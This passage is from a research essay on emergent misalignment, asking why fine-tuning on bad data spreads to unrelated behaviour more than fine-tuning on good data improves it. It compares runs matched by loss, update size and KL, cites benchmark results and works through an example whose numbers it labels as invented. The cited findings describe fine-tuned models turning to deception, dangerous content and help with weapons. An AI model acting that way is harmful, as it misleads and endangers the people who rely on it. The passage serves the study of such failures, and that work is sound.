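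Adjusting the learning rate or the number of updates has a similar flaw. More passes through the good data encourage memorization, and a higher learning rate can damage fluency. These settings can also have large effects of their own, as Schreiber and Goldstein found when they lowered GPT-4o's learning rate.

Rescaling a finished LoRA update requires no further training. If Δ is the weight change, the adjusted model has weights

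$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_0+\alpha\Delta.$$

Setting α = 0.5 halves the parameter change. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) scales the change this way to limit damage from fine-tuning, and chooses α on separate calibration data. A matched comparison should also choose α on separate data, so that the test results cannot influence the choice.

The larger update should be scaled down, since scaling the smaller one up is riskier. *LARA* (2026) tests a related kind of add-on module at up to three times its trained strength. Strengths between zero and the trained value gave intermediate results, but above that value errors compounded when modules sat in several layers. Training never produced the scaled-down model either, so it would be useful to compare it with an ordinary checkpoint that has the same parameter change. If the two methods gave very different gaps, neither could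 safely support a conclusion.

Mukherjee and colleagues provide a good example of the pairing, although they compared updates to early and late layers rather than good and bad data. They paired runs whose rates of unsafe answers in the training domain differed by at most two percentage points, without looking at the rates elsewhere. This gave 302 pairs, and they repeated the pairing with limits of one and five points. Late-layer updates led to less unsafe behavior elsewhere than early-layer updates. The median difference was only 2 points across all pairs, but 28 points among pairs in which both runs were unsafe at least half the time in the training domain. Matching runs at a single rate of unsafe answers could therefore have missed most of the effect.

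### The nearest existing comparisons

Zhang and colleagues compared runs on the same bad data at similar training loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss had the better alignment score.

The largest such difference was 16 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, 4.1 points with 200 everyday questions, and 1.5 points with 320 questions about harmful subjects, so most of the apparent exceptions were probably noise. Misalignment also rose as training loss fell in most of the other combinations of model and data.

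This suggests that, for a given bad dataset, spread depends largely on how well the model has learned the data. It is weaker evidence that no better solution exists, because the search may have been narrow. All the runs used LoRA, and schedules with the same learning rate often had nearly identical loss curves. The comparison also provides no evidence about good data.

The same study also compares good and bad answers more directly. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and paired each with its most upvoted and most downvoted answers. They used answers written by people because text written by a language model can carry hidden traits of that model. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

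The upvoted answers may be the closest existing case of good answers in an unfamiliar style, since forum posts by chemists are probably fairly surprising to a chat model. Training on them made the model's conduct worse, though it should have improved if surprise only amplified whatever the data taught. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that surprising but harmless data can weaken safety. But popular answers are not always good examples for an assistant, because they can be curt or leave out safety warnings, and a judge might mark a model down for copying these faults.

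Zhang and colleagues sorted the answers by votes, not loss, so the difference between the two sets could reflect either worse content or greater surprise. Measuring the starting model's loss on both sets would take little compute and would show whether the downvoted answers were more surprising to it.

Domingues and colleagues' EMERGE benchmark, which pairs good and bad datasets, is the best starting point for a full test. But identical training settings do not guarantee changes of similar size. Averaged over the bad datasets, the shift toward misbehavior ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. One possible reason is that LoRA adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of the Qwen model's 64 layers.

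Anyone with the benchmark's 208 trained adapters (the LoRA updates from its good and bad runs) could measure the parameter change and KL of each, then scale down the larger update in every pair. Computing the missing pre-update losses requires only the datasets and the starting models.

### Allowing for headroom

Headroom remains a problem even when runs are matched. Domingues and colleagues divide every change by the model's room to get worse, even when the model improves. This makes bad runs comparable across behaviors, but it understates the effect of good runs when the model rarely misbehaves to begin with.

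The table below is a rough recalculation from their averages. It shows the good run's change as a share of the improvement that was possible. The last column compares changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of bad answers to other answers.

| Behavior | Bad data: share of room to get worse | Good data: share of room to improve | Bad change ÷ good change, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 43% | 10% | 4.4 |
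| Dangerous content | 18% | 23% | 5.1 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 4% | 32% | 1.5 |

Good data looks stronger than bad data on the last two behaviors when each effect is measured as a share of the change possible in its direction. But this measure is biased toward good data. Only about 6% of the starting models' answers contained dangerous content, so removing 1.5 percentage points counts as almost a quarter of the possible improvement. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, and on that scale bad data still had the larger effect on all three behaviors. The tenfold difference in the benchmark's overall averages therefore seems to exaggerate a real gap.

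The scale matters because equal changes in log-odds can produce unequal changes in percentage points, and the same is true of changes on a probit scale. If a model gives bad answers 1% of the time, raising the log-odds by 2 brings the rate to 6.9%, and lowering them by 2 brings it to 0.14%. In percentage points, the first change is almost seven times as large as the second. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, explains that two influences can seem to interact on a probability scale but add up on a probit or logit (log-odds) scale.

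But a transformation can't recover information that the test never collected. In simulations from *Robustness of statistical methods*, a real difference between two groups shrank toward zero as more scores hit the floor or ceiling, even after a logit transformation. If a model gives no bad answers in 400 attempts, its true rate of bad answers could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

Log-probability margins, which Nadaf used, avoid this floor because they measure a preference even between answers the model would almost never write. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports both margins and misalignment rates for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On ten validation pairs, the average shifts toward the misaligned answer were nearly identical (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290), while the misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. So the margin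 can miss differences in what models write. The medical model had also generated the fixed answers, which may have favored changes like its own. A fair comparison of good and bad runs should use answers that neither model generated and report misalignment rates as well as margins.

The most reliable remedy is again to start from an undecided model. Measuring several behaviors separately also helps. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. In a typical pair, the two models' shifts in at least one behavior still differed by 0.28.

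The size of the gap also depends on the judge. In 11 of Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons between good and bad medical advice, the gap on do-it-yourself questions was between 34 and 96 percentage points with their own judge, but between −0.3 and 10 points with the original judge and its instructions. Researchers should choose a judge before they decide how large a gap they have to explain.

### An invented example

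All the numbers in this example are invented. A model gives sound advice about car repair but behaves badly in 50% of a set of unrelated test scenarios. Training on bad repair advice raises that rate by 24 points, to 74%, and training on good advice lowers it by 4 points, to 46%. The raw gap between the sizes of the two changes is therefore 20 points. The excess loss is 1.4 nats per token for the bad answers and 0.6 for the good ones.

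The researchers keep the good run as it is and bring the bad run into line with it in four different ways:

| Comparison (invented numbers) | Bad run worsens by | Good run improves by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings, no matching | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| Bad answers with an excess loss of 0.6 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Bad update scaled to the same norm | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Bad update scaled to the same KL on car repair | 9 | 4 | 5 |
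| Bad update scaled to the same KL on unrelated prompts | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Matching on loss halves the 20-point gap. If the less surprising bad answers are as harmful as the originals, surprise accounts for those 10 points. Matching on norm removes 13 points, which suggests that the bad updates were also larger for reasons other than surprise. The last row explains the least, although it looks like the most successful match, because if the KL on the unrelated prompts is 0.006 nats, neither run can change the rate there by more than about 5.5 points.

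The researchers then match in the other direction, rewriting the good answers until their excess loss is also 1.4. The good run now improves the model by 10 points, and the gap is 14. Surprise accounts for 6 points by this match and 10 by the other. Both figures are valid, and the researchers should report both, because extra surprise strengthens the two kinds of training by different amounts.

They also train a copy on morally neutral text with an excess loss of 1.4, and its rate of bad behavior rises by 3 points. Relative to this copy, the bad answers raise the rate by 21 points and the rewritten good answers lower it by 13, so content accounts for 8 points of the original 14-point gap. The other 6 points come from a general effect of fine-tuning, which the researchers would have wrongly attributed to the bad data without the neutral run.

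Finally, the researchers repeat every run with several random seeds. If results vary by 4 points between seeds, a single pair of runs is not enough to tell a gap of 5 points from no gap.

### What the rival accounts predict

The table shows what four explanations of the gap predict for each matched comparison. It leaves out matching on KL on unrelated prompts, because all four predict a small gap when that KL is small.

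| Account | Equal excess loss | Equal parameter change | Equal KL on the training domain | Undecided starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Gap closes | Closes if surprise works through the size of the change | Closes if surprise works through output change | Closes if good and bad answers are equally surprising |
| Shared direction, such as a malicious persona | Remains | May shrink, but remains | May shrink, but remains | Remains unless good conduct has an equally accessible direction |
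| General damage from fine-tuning | Remains, and surprising good answers may do harm | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Headroom | Remains | Remains | Remains | Closes |

Matching on pre-update loss best separates surprise from the other explanations, and a neutral fine-tuning run helps identify general damage. The upvoted chemistry answers suggest that general damage is a serious possibility.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) also gives some support for a shared direction. It reports that the gradients of insecure-code examples resemble those of the model's own harmful outputs more than the gradients of closely matched secure code do. The two kinds of code were similar in surface form but may have had different losses, so surprise could contribute to this difference. Repeating the test on examples with equal loss would show how much of the resemblance depends on content.

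After matching on loss, the most likely result is probably a smaller gap between how far bad and good fine-tuning spread. The remaining gap could have a cause other than surprise, or average loss could be a poor measure of surprise. Researchers could test this by matching again on the loss of only the tokens that carry the good or bad advice. If the gap shrank further, average loss had probably missed some of the important surprise. If it stayed the same, another cause would be more likely.

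The matches could also give different results. If matching on parameter change closed the gap but matching on loss did not, the size of the update would matter, but something other than surprise would be making the bad updates larger. If only matching on loss closed the gap, surprise would matter mainly through the direction of the update or the layers it affects.
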